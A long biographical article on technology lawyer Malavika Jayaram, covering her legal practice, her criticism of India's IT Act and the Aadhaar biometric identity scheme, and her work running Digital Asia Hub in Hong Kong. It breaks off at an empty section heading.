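# Malavika Jayaram: from technology lawyer in London and Bangalore to director of Digital Asia Hub

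## Legal training and practice in India and London

Malavika Jayaram is an Indian technology lawyer who became the first executive director of Digital Asia Hub, a think tank in Hong Kong on the internet and society. She practised law in London and Bangalore, then moved into research on privacy and on India's national biometric identity scheme, and later convened discussions of artificial intelligence in Asia. Before turning to privacy, she had worked as a commercial lawyer for a global law firm, a bank and industrial companies. India had no general data protection law while she practised there.

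Most of what is on record about her early career comes from short professional biographies. The fullest is a 2012 directory entry, preserved in the Centre for Internet and Society's *WHO's WHO LEGAL names Malavika Jayaram as one of the top lawyers*. The Centre was a research non-profit in Bangalore where she held a fellowship. Later biographies repeat one another almost word for word, so for most purposes they count as one account. For example, *Malavika Jayaram*, published by EPIC, an American privacy group on whose advisory board she sat, shares whole sentences with the notice that Digital Asia Hub issued on her appointment in 2015.

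### Technology law and data protection law

A technology lawyer applies mostly ordinary law, such as contract and copyright, to software, computers and communications. Much of the work is drafting. If a bank hires a supplier to build a payments system, for example, the contract has to state who will own the code, how fast the supplier must repair a fault, who bears the loss if the system fails for a day, and whether the bank may share the software with its subsidiaries. *TMT in India* (technology, media and telecoms), from the directory publisher Legal 500, lists the regular work of one Indian practice: contracts to develop, license, maintain and integrate software, web hosting agreements, terms of use for websites, and company policies on security and data.

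Data protection law is narrower and governs how organisations may collect, use, keep and share information about people. India's present statute, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, is a fair example. According to Chambers and Partners' *Data Protection & Privacy 2024* (2024), consent under the Act must be free, specific, informed and unconditional. The person must give it through a clear affirmative action, and it covers only the purpose the organisation has specified. The organisation must also provide a notice in plain language, either before or when it asks for consent. The Act also permits certain "legitimate uses" on a basis other than consent.

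None of that was in force while Jayaram practised. The main Indian statute on online conduct was the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act), which Parliament amended in 2008. The Indian law firm Khaitan & Co (2021) says the Act deals mainly with information security and has no comprehensive rules on the processing or transfer of personal data. Information security involves preventing outsiders from breaking in and taking records. Data protection also covers what the company itself does with those records, including whether it should have collected them at all, so a company with strong security can still fall short on data protection.

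### Bangalore, Chicago and the 1997 course

Jayaram took her first law degree at the National Law School of India in Bangalore. The school admitted about 80 students a year through a national examination and taught arts and law together in a five-year course. Its stated aim was to train lawyers who would deliver social justice. She then took a master's degree in law (LL.M.) at Northwestern University in Chicago. None of the biographies gives a year for either degree. The *Research Report 2019* of the SMU School of Law in Singapore, which later employed her, also lists both degrees. It is better evidence than another conference page because a university has some reason to check the qualifications of the people it hires.

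According to a 2015 notice from Digital Asia Hub, Jayaram taught India's first course on information technology and law in 1997. The Berkman Klein Center, Harvard University's research centre on the internet and society, repeats the claim on her current page and adds "(not a typo)" after the year. Neither source, nor any of the other biographies that include the claim, states where she taught the course, how long it ran or who took it. The 2012 directory entry does not mention the course.

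The claim of "first" therefore rests on her own account and those of organisations she has worked with, and no independent confirmation has been found. But the date makes the claim plausible. According to Magzter's *Cyber Law New Legislations Will Increase Demand for Cyber Lawyers*, India was responding to a United Nations General Assembly resolution of January 1997, which asked member states to pass laws promoting electronic commerce, and the IT Act followed only in 2000. A course in 1997 would have come three years before the country had a statute on the subject.

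Its teacher would have had to work largely from general law, some of it very old. Khaitan & Co give the example of section 403 of the Indian Penal Code, which dates from 1860 and punishes the dishonest misappropriation of movable property. The definition of movable property does not expressly include data, but prosecutors may still bring a case of data theft under the section. It is unknown whether Jayaram's students studied that section, but most of the subject at the time involved applying old legal categories to new objects.

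At least one other institution also claims a "first": the Asian School of Cyber Laws calls itself India's first cyber law school and dates its teaching from 1999. Both claims can be true, because the school's is about an institution and a later date, but its claim shows how freely people in this field use the word. An elective at another Indian university in 1996 would have left very little trace, so it is safest to say that Jayaram taught one of the earliest such courses in India and describes it as the first.

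### Eight years in London

According to the 2012 entry, Jayaram spent eight years in London and moved to India in 2006. If she moved directly from London, she had arrived there in about 1998. The entry also describes her as a lawyer with more than 15 years' experience, which means her legal career began in 1997 or slightly earlier. These dates are compatible but leave little room between events, and they place the Northwestern degree close to the 1997 course. They are estimates based on round numbers, and no biography gives the time she spent with each of her two London employers.

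Jayaram worked on intellectual property and information technology in the Communications, Media & Technology group at Allen & Overy, a global law firm. The Berkman Klein Center lists her as an associate, a qualified lawyer who is not a partner. Her directory entry also describes her as "dual-qualified", meaning entitled to practise in two legal systems. It does not name them, but they are presumably those of India and England.

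She then moved to Citigroup, the American bank, as vice president and counsel in its technology legal team. The Berkman Klein Center places the post in the bank's division for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. At a large bank, "vice president" is a middle grade that many employees hold. Moving in-house probably mattered more than the title, because a bank's own counsel has one client and sees what happens after a contract is signed, while a lawyer at a firm advises different clients, sometimes the supplier of a system and sometimes the customer.

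According to the 2012 entry, Jayaram ended her time at Citigroup as a senior business analyst. Nearly every later biography omits this job, her last in London. Business analysts generally work out what a company needs a computer system to do and write requirements for the people who build it. The work is related to legal work but not part of it. No record describes what she did in the role, so it would be speculative to credit it with her later interest in how governments design identity systems.

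### A partner in Bangalore

She became a partner at Jayaram & Jayaram, a Bangalore firm, though the year is not on record. She was still a partner in 2012, but by 2015 Digital Asia Hub referred to her partnership in the past tense.

According to the directory entry reproduced by the Centre for Internet and Society, her practice covered corporate deals and technology-heavy transactions, within India and across borders. Her clients came from aerospace, automotive, hydraulics, pharmaceuticals, information technology, e-commerce and communications. She also advised start-ups, educational institutions and artists on digital rights, cultural heritage and the distribution of creative work. Digitally Connected's *Malavika Jayaram* adds scientists to the list. This unusual mix suggests a general commercial practice with a personal interest attached more than a specialist privacy practice.

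The law on personal data was unsettled throughout this period. Ananthapur traced its development in 2011. A Personal Data Protection Bill reached Parliament on 8 December 2006, the year Jayaram moved back, and later lapsed. On 18 October 2010 a government department published an approach paper for a privacy law. On 11 April 2011 the communications ministry issued several sets of rules under the amended IT Act. One set laid down security practices for organisations handling sensitive personal data, and the others dealt with online intermediaries and cybercafés.

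Contracts filled part of the gap. Ananthapur noted that since 2001 the European Commission had authorised organisations in the European Union to use standard clauses in their agreements with organisations outside it. An Indian supplier that signed these clauses took on duties towards its European customer's data that no Indian statute imposed, but the clauses gave no equivalent protection to people in India whose data the supplier held. A lawyer who handled cross-border technology deals in Bangalore would have been well placed to notice the difference, although Jayaram's biographies do not list individual transactions and so do not show whether she drafted such clauses herself.

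She left legal practice gradually. From 2009 she held a fellowship at the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) alongside the partnership, and her CIS author page, *Malavika Jayaram*, lists both roles together. The Berkman Klein Center attributes her move into civil society and academia to her activism on biometric identifiers, data privacy and inequality.

### What the directories measured

Jayaram's biographies repeatedly mention her professional distinctions. *The International Who's Who of Internet, e-Commerce & Data Protection Lawyers* included her among ten practitioners from India in its 2012 edition and listed her again in the 2013 edition. In August 2013, she was one of eight women in a survey called "40 under 45".

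The directory came from Who's Who Legal, which ranks lawyers by reputation. Hunton & Williams (2012), an American law firm with five lawyers in the same edition, quoted the publisher as saying that it surveyed general counsel (companies' chief lawyers) and lawyers in private practice around the world. CIS also reported peer review and independent research. Her inclusion therefore means that clients and fellow lawyers nominated her or spoke well of her when asked. As far as those descriptions show, no one systematically examined her contracts or results.

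The listing of only ten Indian lawyers may mean that Jayaram stood near the top of a large field, or that few Indian lawyers then did enough of this work for an international survey to include them. The second explanation seems more likely, or at least the survey seems to have covered Western firms more thoroughly, since Hunton & Williams alone had half as many entries as all of India.

Directories are also a business. The India Business Law Journal, a different publisher, says its editors choose its list of 100 Indian lawyers from nominations and charge no fee for entry, then sell the chosen lawyers space for a biography and contact details. There is no evidence that Jayaram paid for anything. But a directory entry can combine the editors' selection with a biography that the lawyer supplies, so her selection in 2012 counts as an outside judgement, while the career details printed under it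 do not.

The "40 under 45" survey is harder to assess. Cyber Dialogue, a conference where she spoke, reported in 2014 that Law Business Research of London had run the survey and that Jayaram "was voted" one of India's leading lawyers. Later biographies repeat the phrase without identifying the voters or the criteria. If the list had 40 names, as its title suggests, the eight women on it made up a fifth.

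Jayaram was still being commended as a data lawyer more than two years after she began running a think tank. In its 2018 analysis of data lawyers, Who's Who Legal praised her "exceptional expertise in data policy and e-commerce law" and called her highly visible in the market, according to *Malavika Jayaram* by the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The praise may well have been deserved, but it can hardly have reflected a current client practice.

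### The India chapter and the unfinished question of the PhD

Her writing from this period is better evidence than the rankings because readers can judge it directly. She wrote the India chapter for the data protection and privacy volume of *Getting the Deal Through*, a series of guides for legal practitioners. The 2012 directory entry listed the volume as due that year, and Cyber Dialogue still named her as the chapter's author in 2014. The 2011 rules were barely a year old and India had no general data protection statute, so a chapter on India had to cover a patchwork of rules. Her monograph on privacy and identity in India was also due before the end of 2012, according to the same entry, but her later biographies do not mention one.

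She was also working on a doctorate. The 2012 entry describes it as being on data protection and privacy, with a focus on India's electronic government schemes and the new biometric identity project. Human Rights Estonia's *Malavika Jayaram*, a conference biography from about the same time, calls her a "PhD scholar". By 2014, Cyber Dialogue described the thesis in more detail, saying it would use the biometric project to examine the growth of privacy law and public argument about privacy in India. Digital Asia Hub's 2015 notice describes her as "working towards a PhD in law". None of the four sources names the university.

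Jayaram's biographies stop mentioning the doctorate after 2015. It is absent from her later Digital Asia Hub staff biography and from IAPP's *Malavika Jayaram*, a privacy professionals' association's speaker page for a 2023 conference. The strongest evidence is the SMU School of Law report for 2019, whose faculty pages list PhDs for several of her colleagues but only an LL.M. and an LL.B. for Jayaram. No reliable source records that she completed the degree, so the title "Dr." would be a mistake.

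The mistake is easy to make because another lawyer, Malavika Raghavan, has a similar name and career. After qualifying in India in 2008, Raghavan also worked at Allen & Overy in London, for nearly six years, according to the University of Michigan's *Malavika Raghavan*. By 2008, Jayaram had been back in India for two years. Raghavan went on to doctoral research in law at the London School of Economics, on the digital delivery of welfare payments in India, according to LSE's *Malavika Raghavan*. Her thesis is close in subject to the one Jayaram had planned.

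## Privacy, consent and biometric identity: the fellowships in Bangalore and at Harvard

Jayaram left legal practice gradually, over about six years. Between 2009 and 2015 she held research posts in Bangalore, in Philadelphia and at Harvard, and wrote mostly about the amended IT Act and Aadhaar, India's national scheme that gives each resident a 12-digit number tied to fingerprints, iris scans and a photograph. In her early writing she calls it UID, for Unique Identity. In much of this work she asks whether people consent to hand over their data when they have little choice.

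### Bangalore, Philadelphia and Harvard

Jayaram became a fellow of CIS in 2009, when it was about a year old, and the *Centre for Internet and Society* annual report for 2009–10 lists her as one. According to a later CIS profile (Rao, *Fellows*), she helped start its privacy programme. This is plausible, though the programme probably began in 2010 or 2011, slightly after she became a fellow. The 2009–10 report divides the centre's work into eight themes, none of them privacy. By March 2013, according to the *Centre for Internet and Society* report for 2012–13, CIS had completed two years of research on privacy in Asia with Privacy International, a British campaign group. She also did research for *In the Wake of Aadhaar* (2013), a Bangalore study of digital government.

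In 2012–13 she was a visiting scholar at the Annenberg School for Communication at the University of Pennsylvania. According to Human Rights Estonia, her subjects there were freedom of speech, internet policy and privacy. She is not on the list of fellows in the CIS report for that year, possibly because of the Annenberg post, although her biographies describe her CIS fellowship as unbroken from 2009.

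She became a fellow of Harvard's Berkman Center in 2013. Her biographies differ on how long she stayed. EPIC gives "over two years", while Rao and Digital Asia Hub both give three. The difference is probably mostly rounding. If she arrived in autumn 2013 and left in November 2015 to launch a think tank in Hong Kong, she would have served a little over two years, across three academic years. The EPIC profile also uses the centre's old name, so it probably dates from before July 2016, closer to the events. She also held fellowships at the University of Sydney and at the Institute for Technology & Society in Rio de Janeiro, but no biography dates them or describes the work.

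The Berkman Klein Center dates the end of her CIS fellowship to "CIS' closure in 2025". Other sources confirm only part of this. An Indian non-profit needs a renewable government certificate to receive money from abroad. The home ministry refused to renew CIS's certificate, and The Goan's *Volunteering and government controls* quotes CIS's announcement that it had to "halt all programmatic activities supported by these funds immediately". *India cut off from Wiki money* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2025) dates the halt of its Wikipedia programme to 9 April 2025 and reports that there was no public explanation for the refusal. The Caravan's *Guilt by Association* (July 2026) puts the number of organisations that have lost their certificates under the Modi government at nearly 22,000.

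The Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) went on publishing for some weeks. The latest article on its news page is a brief on platform workers dated 31 May 2025, and no article there announces a closure. The loss of foreign funds is certain, but the claim that CIS closed therefore depends on the Harvard profile, which probably reflects Jayaram's own account.

### The amended IT Act

Jayaram's first substantial criticism of Indian law for CIS, in August 2010, began with its language. After close to a decade of working with English and European statutes, she found Indian drafting antique and imprecise. Parliament had put quaint-looking words such as "annoyance" and "inconvenience" into a criminal offence, so a person who sent an email in order to annoy someone could go to prison. A commentary on the amendments, which CIS had already commissioned from the Chennai advocate Ananth Padmanabhan,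 raised the same objection.

Her comments on data protection were more technical. Section 43A of the Act made organisations liable for negligent security in handling "sensitive personal data or information", but did not define the phrase. The Act also failed to distinguish a data controller, who decides what happens to data, from a data processor, who handles it on instructions. If a hospital ordered a contractor to keep patients' records for ever and the records leaked, liability under European law would depend on what each had decided and done. As she read the Indian provisions, whoever possessed the data could be liable, even a firm with no say over it. The provisions also did not cover paper files and gave no guidance on consent, accuracy or purpose. Section 72A mainly punished disclosure by people who had obtained the data under a service contract. She concluded that the Act was designed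 to reassure the outsourcing industry and give companies "a stick to beat errant employees with".

She also objected to the rules for blocking websites. Ordinarily, the person responsible for a page could reply to a committee before officials blocked it. In an emergency, rule 9 let officials block it without a prior hearing. The committee that reviewed these decisions met only once every two months, so a site blocked by mistake could stay offline for that long. She acknowledged that some people thought such powers were justified after the Mumbai attacks of November 2008.

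Her sharpest remarks were about the offence of "cyber terrorism", which carried life imprisonment and which she said could extend to information likely to injure decency or morality, or to defame someone. This was a slight overstatement, because the offence requires unauthorised access to restricted information, so defamation alone would not be enough. But "restricted" is a loose term for a crime with that penalty.

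### What became of the Act

The government's rules of April 2011 addressed one of her complaints by supplying the missing definition of sensitive data, which included passwords, health records and biometric information. But section 43A applied only to companies and other commercial bodies. It did not cover the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), the government body that runs Aadhaar and was then building the country's largest biometric collection.

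On 24 March 2015, in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*, the Supreme Court struck down section 66A, which contained the "annoyance" offence. The judges agreed with Jayaram about the wording of offences, holding that the section's terms were so vague that neither citizens nor police could tell what it prohibited. They also held that it reached a great deal of lawful speech. But they disagreed with her about website blocking, and upheld the power to block and the rules made under it because they considered the safeguards sufficient.

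In 2010 she expected Aadhaar to prompt a general data protection law, but wondered whether it would lead only to a narrower one about the scheme itself. Parliament passed the narrower law, the Aadhaar Act, in 2016 and a general one, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, in 2023. The 2023 Act separates those who decide how to use data from those who process it for them, as she had asked. But it has no special category for sensitive data and leaves out paper records that nobody has digitised, so two of the gaps she listed remain.

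CIS commented on draft rules for the 2023 Act in March 2025, about a month before it announced the halt to its programmes. The government issued the final rules that November and gave organisations 18 months to meet their main duties. On that timetable, section 43A stays in force until May 2027. The Act's amendment to the Right to Information Act applied at once, making it easier for officials to refuse requests for personal information. SFLC.in, an Indian digital rights group, issued a statement on the amendment on 17 November 2025.

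### How Aadhaar identifies a person

Aadhaar has two functions, which fail in different ways. The first is enrolment. An operator records a resident's name, date of birth, sex and address, takes a photograph, and scans all ten fingers and both irises. UIDAI's computers then compare the new biometrics with those of everyone already enrolled, to try to ensure that nobody holds two numbers. If nothing matches, the resident receives a number.

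The second job is authentication. A person who wants a service gives the number and, typically, puts a finger on a scanner. Because the person has already stated who they are, the system compares that print only with the one stored under the number and returns a yes or a no. UIDAI also accepts iris scans, face images and codes sent to a registered phone.

About 1.3 billion people held a live Aadhaar number in 2025. By the end of April that year, UIDAI had counted more than 150 billion authentications, an average of over 100 per holder.

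Jayaram (2013) made her fullest case against the scheme in *India's Identity Crisis*, an essay in the Berkman Center's annual report on the state of the internet. Enrolment then stood at almost 530 million, and her first premise was that nobody had tested biometrics on such a large population. Size matters most at enrolment, when each newcomer is compared with everyone already in the database. Suppose two strangers' records match by mistake once in every billion comparisons. In a company with 1,000 employees, one newcomer in a million would wrongly appear to be enrolled already. In a database of 530 million, the same error rate would produce about 0.53 false matches for every newcomer, making the system useless. UIDAI collected ten fingerprints and scans of both irises from each person to push the error rate far below that. The essay gives no measured error rates, so on this point it makes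 a good case for testing but does not show that the system failed.

### When the fingerprint fails

Her second premise was that manual labour erodes fingerprints and that malnutrition and cataracts can affect the eyes. The people whose biometrics are hardest to read are therefore often those who most need welfare.

A woman who breaks stones for a living might collect subsidised grain each month from a ration shop by giving her Aadhaar number and pressing a finger to the dealer's scanner. If years of work have flattened the ridges of her fingerprints, the new image may not match the stored one closely enough, and the system returns a "no", as it would for an impostor. She can try her other fingers, and she may still get through if the shop has an iris scanner, or if she has a registered phone and a signal. Otherwise, she gets her grain only if the dealer has permission to override the machine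 and chooses to use it. Her fingers will be no better next month. A low average failure rate can conceal the fact that the same people are affected again and again.

Supporters of Aadhaar would answer that she may have been worse off before. Many poor Indians had no identity papers, so they could not open a bank account or prove a claim, and other people could draw rations under invented names. Jayaram agreed that the lack of documents "does need to be addressed", but she doubted that Aadhaar was the best way to do it, or that it could succeed without repairs to other failing institutions. At the ration shop, for example, a fingerprint check can stop a stranger from collecting the woman's grain, but the dealer can still hand her four kilos and record five.

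She also gave a less obvious example of exclusion. The enrolment form offered a transgender category, which seemed to recognise transgender people, but some people in the LGBT community asked whether someone could later use the list to target them. That risk depends mainly on who can see the database and what laws restrain them. In 2013 no statute governed the scheme, and a parliamentary committee had rejected the government's first bill.

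Jayaram returned to the body's unreliability in a later talk at Data & Society, when she was running Digital Asia Hub. She argued that the state imagines it can fix citizens in place by measuring them, although bodies change and the measurements work unevenly across racial groups. According to the abstract, the talk would also cover the "hacks" that people under surveillance use to push back. Her May 2014 talk at Harvard was billed as including similar stories, some of them funny, of people turning the scheme to their own purposes.

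### Linked databases and scope creep

UIDAI relied on a large network of public and private registrars to enrol people, and the registrars in turn used operators. Jayaram argued that each extra party added a chance of error, fraud or a leak. No single agency could have reached hundreds of millions of people so quickly, but speed does not make the copies of their data any safer. A leaked biometric is worse than a leaked password because its owner cannot change it. *Does Size Matter?* (2014), the Berkman Center's abstract of the Harvard talk, calls this risk "the body as password".

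She was more worried that the number could link separate records about a person. Her 2013 essay names several other government projects, among them a central system for monitoring communications and the National Intelligence Grid, which aimed to combine up to 21 databases on tax, travel, card payments, immigration and other matters. Files on one person are hard to combine when each agency spells the name differently, and a shared number removes that difficulty. She thought this would make an identity scheme the connecting part of "a massive surveillance state". She was forecasting what the government could build, and the essay does not show that officials had already used the number to connect the databases.

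By the time of the Harvard talk, enrolment had reached almost 600 million. The Harvard Crimson reported that she showed the audience advertisements urging Indians to enrol and "feel proud to be Indian". She told them that the government was not only selling identification, but that "they sell it as identity". In her abstract, she also described a "welfare industrial complex" that treats the poor as the next emerging market, and warned that governments elsewhere might import the system once India had tested it on people with little power to refuse.

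Aadhaar was already showing scope creep, the gradual use of a system beyond its announced purpose. The government had launched it as voluntary, but providers of one service after another, from cooking gas to driving licences, began to ask for it. In September 2013 the Supreme Court ruled in an interim order that nobody should suffer for lacking a number. The government asked the judges to modify the order, and UIDAI argued that a purely voluntary scheme would damage welfare programmes. That argument has some merit, since a check for duplicate claimants works poorly if claimants can skip it. But it also supports much of her point, because a scheme that works only when nearly everyone joins will always create pressure to make joining compulsory.

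### Consent without a way to refuse

Jayaram's most careful treatment of consent is an August 2015 article for Scroll.in, an Indian news site. In it, she gave three reasons to doubt the Attorney General's assurance to the Supreme Court that the government would inform the public, then enrol people by consent, and use their biometrics only for social benefit schemes.

The first argument is that consent means little when refusing means going without something essential. If the stone-breaker may decline a number but cannot collect grain without one, her signature shows only that she needs food. Jayaram called such a scheme "mandatory by stealth". This is the strongest of the three arguments, and it does not assume that anyone will misuse the data.

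Her second reason was that informed consent requires a person to know every intended use of their data, present and future, which she thought was impossible. This standard is probably too strict, since it would also rule out valid consent to a hospital record or a bank account. Data protection law usually requires only consent to a stated purpose, and a fresh legal basis if the purpose changes. Her complaint was still fair, because no such statute covered Aadhaar in 2015.

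The third was practical, since even honest officials could not vouch for every registrar, agent and vendor with data on its servers. The Attorney General had also argued that privacy was not violated as long as nobody shared the data. Jayaram answered that the scheme was a network of transactions, and that privacy was at risk at collection, in storage and in use. Small facts also become more revealing when combined. A record that someone bought medicine reveals little by itself, but together with a travel record and a welfare claim it may reveal the buyer's illness and the town where she went for treatment.

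### Privacy and equality

Supporters of Aadhaar often treated privacy as a Western idea, or as a worry for people who already had enough to eat. Jayaram wrote in the same article that critics of the scheme earned labels such as "elitist", "Luddite" and, her favourite, "privacy fascist". She admitted that part of the difficulty was that privacy harms are hard to see, and few people feel the same way about a profile of their shopping as they do about a bombing.

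She replied that privacy is often a means to equal treatment. Examiners mark anonymous papers without bias, anonymous browsing helps shoppers get the same prices, and anonymity lets marginal groups speak without fear. Technical systems do not treat everyone equally, she argued, and tend to reproduce existing differences in power. A reader who did not care about privacy could therefore still be an "equality fascist" and object to Aadhaar on those grounds.

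The argument answers the charge of elitism well, since rich people can often refuse to give data that poor claimants must hand over. It is less convincing as a case against identification itself. An anonymous exam hides facts that should not affect the mark, but a welfare office has to know something about the claimant, and a government that wants to reduce inequality needs to know who is poor. Her examples support limits on how much each office can learn and on whether it can pass the information on.

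### The Supreme Court's rulings of 2017 and 2018

The government had also argued in the Aadhaar litigation that India's constitution contained no fundamental right to privacy. On 24 August 2017, in *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India*, nine judges unanimously held that it did. Any intrusion now needed a basis in law, a legitimate aim and means proportionate to that aim. The leading opinion, by Justice D.Y. Chandrachud for four of the nine, also rejected the idea that privacy concerned only the elite. Jayaram had made a similar argument two years earlier, though many lawyers and activists had made the same case.

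The judgment on Aadhaar itself, on 26 September 2018, was much less favourable to her. The court upheld the scheme for welfare by four to one. The majority accepted that authentication failures would exclude some people, but thought that ending the programme would harm far more, and relied on the government's undertaking to let claimants prove their identity in other ways. That gives the stone-breaker a right to her grain when the scanner fails, provided the dealer knows about the alternative and offers it. The majority also rejected the claim that Aadhaar created a surveillance state, reasoning that UIDAI collected little data and did not record the purpose of each authentication. On consent, it held that the state could make the number a condition of subsidies, because privacy had to be balanced against the right to food and a dignified life.

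The judges agreed with her more on scope creep. They struck down the provision that let private companies demand Aadhaar under a contract, and stopped banks and phone companies from making it compulsory. They also limited how long UIDAI could keep authentication records to six months, but they let the government require Aadhaar for income tax. Chandrachud, the lone dissenter, would have struck down the whole Act and shared her concerns about exclusion and profiling.

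Within a year, Parliament restored some private use of Aadhaar through a 2019 amendment that let banks and phone companies accept it from customers who offered it voluntarily. The government widened access in January 2025 with rules that let private organisations apply to use Aadhaar authentication for services in the public interest.

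## Founding and running Digital Asia Hub

When the Supreme Court recognised a right to privacy in August 2017, Jayaram was in Hong Kong, running Digital Asia Hub (the Hub). She was its first executive director, but other people had conceived it and had a board and a launch plan in place before it had a director.

### A Harvard idea, launched in Hong Kong

The Berkman Center at Harvard conceived the Hub, according to Digital Asia Hub's *Governance* (2015), and academics, senior professionals and entrepreneurs then helped shape it. The partners announced it in Hong Kong on 26 November 2015, in a notice that Harvard republished as the Berkman Center's *New Research Hub Launches to Focus on Digital Asia* (2015). One partner was the Global Network of Internet and Society Research Centers, which the Berkman Center and other academic centres had started in 2012 because they thought internet research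 was poorly coordinated between countries. The Hub was to be a member of this network.

Lokman Tsui, who taught journalism at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and sat on the Hub's steering committee, made the case for it in the notice. Asia already had the most people online and the fastest growth, so it would play a larger part in shaping the internet, and Tsui thought the region needed more independent research to match. The Hub proposed to explore subjects including digital rights, infrastructure, open manufacturing, digital trade and mobile access, and it added artificial intelligence within about a year.

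The Hub launched with a collection of 26 essays, *The Good Life in Asia's Digital 21st Century*, by students and collaborators from across Asia and the Pacific Islands. Before the launch, it co-hosted two panels at an internet governance forum in João Pessoa, Brazil, one on the developing world's place in internet governance and the other on dangerous speech. A survey of attitudes to internet freedom among users in 11 Asian jurisdictions followed in May 2016.

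### What "incubated" and "independent" meant

The Hub describes itself as independent and as "incubated" by the Berkman Center. Incubation is when an established organisation helps a new one until it can run alone. The Center's help included the original plan and several people. Its executive director, Urs Gasser, chaired the Hub's board, and one of its fellows became the Hub's director. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center now labels the project "Spunoff" on its page *Digital Asia Hub*.

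The Hub was an independent non-profit with its own board, and it had to raise its own money. The Board of Management makes the main decisions on finance, research and governance with the steering committee and the executive director. The board's first members were Gasser; Michael Best, who directed a United Nations University institute in Macao; and Yuen Ying Chan, who founded the University of Hong Kong's journalism centre. Digital Asia Hub notes that all three served in a personal capacity, so Gasser did not formally vote on Harvard's behalf. But he also ran the Berkman Center and was unlikely to ignore its interests when he chaired the Hub, so the Hub is best described as legally separate from Harvard but close to it.

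The steering committee advises the board on matters such as research and fundraising strategy. The 18 members listed in Digital Asia Hub's *Steering Committee* (2015) include professors from Seoul, Tokyo, Singapore and Shanghai, several investors and an official of Taiwan's justice ministry. The page is dated 2015, but some of the affiliations on it are more recent.

Individuals, institutions and companies fund Digital Asia Hub. Its *About Us* (2015) lists these three categories but gives no names or amounts. The clearest corporate link is on the steering committee, where Barbara Navarro, a government affairs director at Google Cloud, represents her employer and has no vote. Nearly all the other members serve as individuals.

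The rule keeps Google out of formal decisions, but an adviser on research and fundraising strategy can still influence which projects a small organisation proposes. Google had an interest in those choices because the Hub went on to study the regulation of large platforms and to help rank technology companies on their commitments to human rights. This is a possible conflict of interest, but the seat alone does not show that Google changed any of the Hub's work or was a donor.

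### Jayaram's appointment

Jayaram was probably appointed in late 2015, around the time of the launch, though early 2016 is possible. The launch notice does not mention her. A separate notice of her appointment, which the research network's project manager circulated, says she had spent two years as a Berkman fellow. She had arrived there in 2013. The notice also uses the centre's old name, so it dates from before July 2016. Digital Asia Hub's *Executive Director* (2015) is dated 12 October 2015, six weeks before the launch, but this is weak evidence because the text includes a professional commendation from 2018.

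According to Digital Asia Hub, Jayaram was to run daily operations, build and manage a core team, cultivate sponsors, promote the Hub and work with the board and steering committee on "defining its position and shaping its direction". Most of these duties suggest that the Hub's programme was not yet settled. Other people had conceived the Hub, but much of its development was left to her.

Gasser praised Jayaram's strong network in the region and her ability to build trust across cultures. Chinmayi Arun, who led a research centre at National Law University Delhi, expected Jayaram's connection with South Asia to help the Hub attend to that region's priorities, and valued her ties to Harvard. Tsui thought internet freedom was "under siege everywhere" and that Jayaram had the strength and sensitivity to lead research on it.

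All three held positions at the Hub and were praising their own choice, but their comments do show what they were looking for. They said more about contacts and temperament than about publications, which makes sense for a job that was largely about bringing people together. Arun's point about South Asia was also practical, since the published steering committee list includes no institution from there.

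### The Ethics of Digitalisation

The Hub began its work on artificial intelligence with a series of events in 2016. Its largest projects on other subjects began in 2020 or later. One was the Ethics of Digitalisation, which the Hub led with the Berkman Klein Center and the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin. According to Digital Asia Hub's *The Ethics of Digitalisation* (2022), Germany's President was the project's patron and Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation, supported it.

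Much of the project consisted of research sprints, short online programmes in which students from different countries and disciplines worked together on one problem. The sprint of October 2020 to January 2021 dealt with education during the Covid-19 pandemic. Nearly 40 students from 21 countries took part, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Digital Ethics in Times of Crisis*.

Jayaram and Gasser ran the next one, from March to May 2021. Its 25 students, again from 21 countries, included lawyers, a philosopher and a psychologist. Digital Asia Hub and the Berkman Klein Center asked them for up to ten hours of work a week, including a two-hour group session, and paid each student $1,000 on completion.

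Its subject was digital self-determination, roughly the ability of people and communities to decide how digital technology affects their lives. The idea is close to Jayaram's earlier work on consent, but broader. Someone who enrols in an identity scheme can at best accept or refuse a system that officials have already designed. Self-determination also covers whether she had any say in the design and whether she could get the same service another way.

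The students wrote a Wikipedia entry on the concept together. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Open Access Resources Digital Self-Determination* (2021), they were interested in how much control they had over the text, and in putting it where strangers could rewrite it. They also made videos, and Ambassador Roger Dubach, deputy director of Switzerland's Directorate of International Law, responded to these at a closing event.

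The International Digital Self-Determination Network is some evidence that the sprint had a lasting effect, because its founding partners, which include research centres in Singapore, Munich and New York, had taken part in it. Each member is applying the idea of digital self-determination to a different sector, such as finance, migration or tourism, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *International Digital Self-Determination Network*. The partners might have formed a network anyway, but the sprint had brought them together on the subject. One participant also said that the sprint had inspired them to be "entrepreneurial in fostering inclusive discussions", though this is weaker evidence because the quotation comes from an organiser's website.

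In autumn 2021 the Hub ran a three-week clinic on cities and digital ethics. Students drew attention to the role residents play in designing a city and to the city's hidden infrastructure. The Berlin institute published the final report on the whole project.

### Platform Futures

Platform Futures, the Hub's other main project of the period, ran from 2020 to 2023, according to Jayaram's Harvard profile. The public part began on 14 January 2021. Platforms here are digital services on which other people trade, publish or build, such as app stores and social networks. Digital Asia Hub's *Launching a new program on Platform Futures* (2021) argued that the Asia-Pacific had its own regulatory, social and cultural problems with platforms but featured less in the global debate. The project was meant to correct this imbalance by bringing together academics and other experts already working on the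 region.

The expert network held its first meeting online on 3 February 2021. The Hub published notes without the speakers' names, under the Chatham House rule. Members later contributed interviews, case studies and reviews to a comparative series called "Small Books for Big Platforms". In 2022 the Hub added roundtables with academics and policymakers on subjects such as consumer rights, access to platforms in South Asia and the European Union's new laws on digital markets and services. In April 2023 it held a three-week workshop for scholars and practitioners based on the main points from the roundtables.

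China imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in June 2020, after the mass protests of 2019. On 9 June 2021, the Hub held a panel on mobile technology as part of the project, at which King-wa Fu of the University of Hong Kong spoke about how anti-government protesters had used platforms in 2019. The Hub put the talk online as *Spotlight King-wa Fu on Platforms and Protests in Hong Kong* (2021), so it was evidently still willing to discuss the protests publicly under its own name. A single panel doesn't show how conditions under the law affected the Hub's funding, staff or choice of subjects.

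### Books, rankings and a conference

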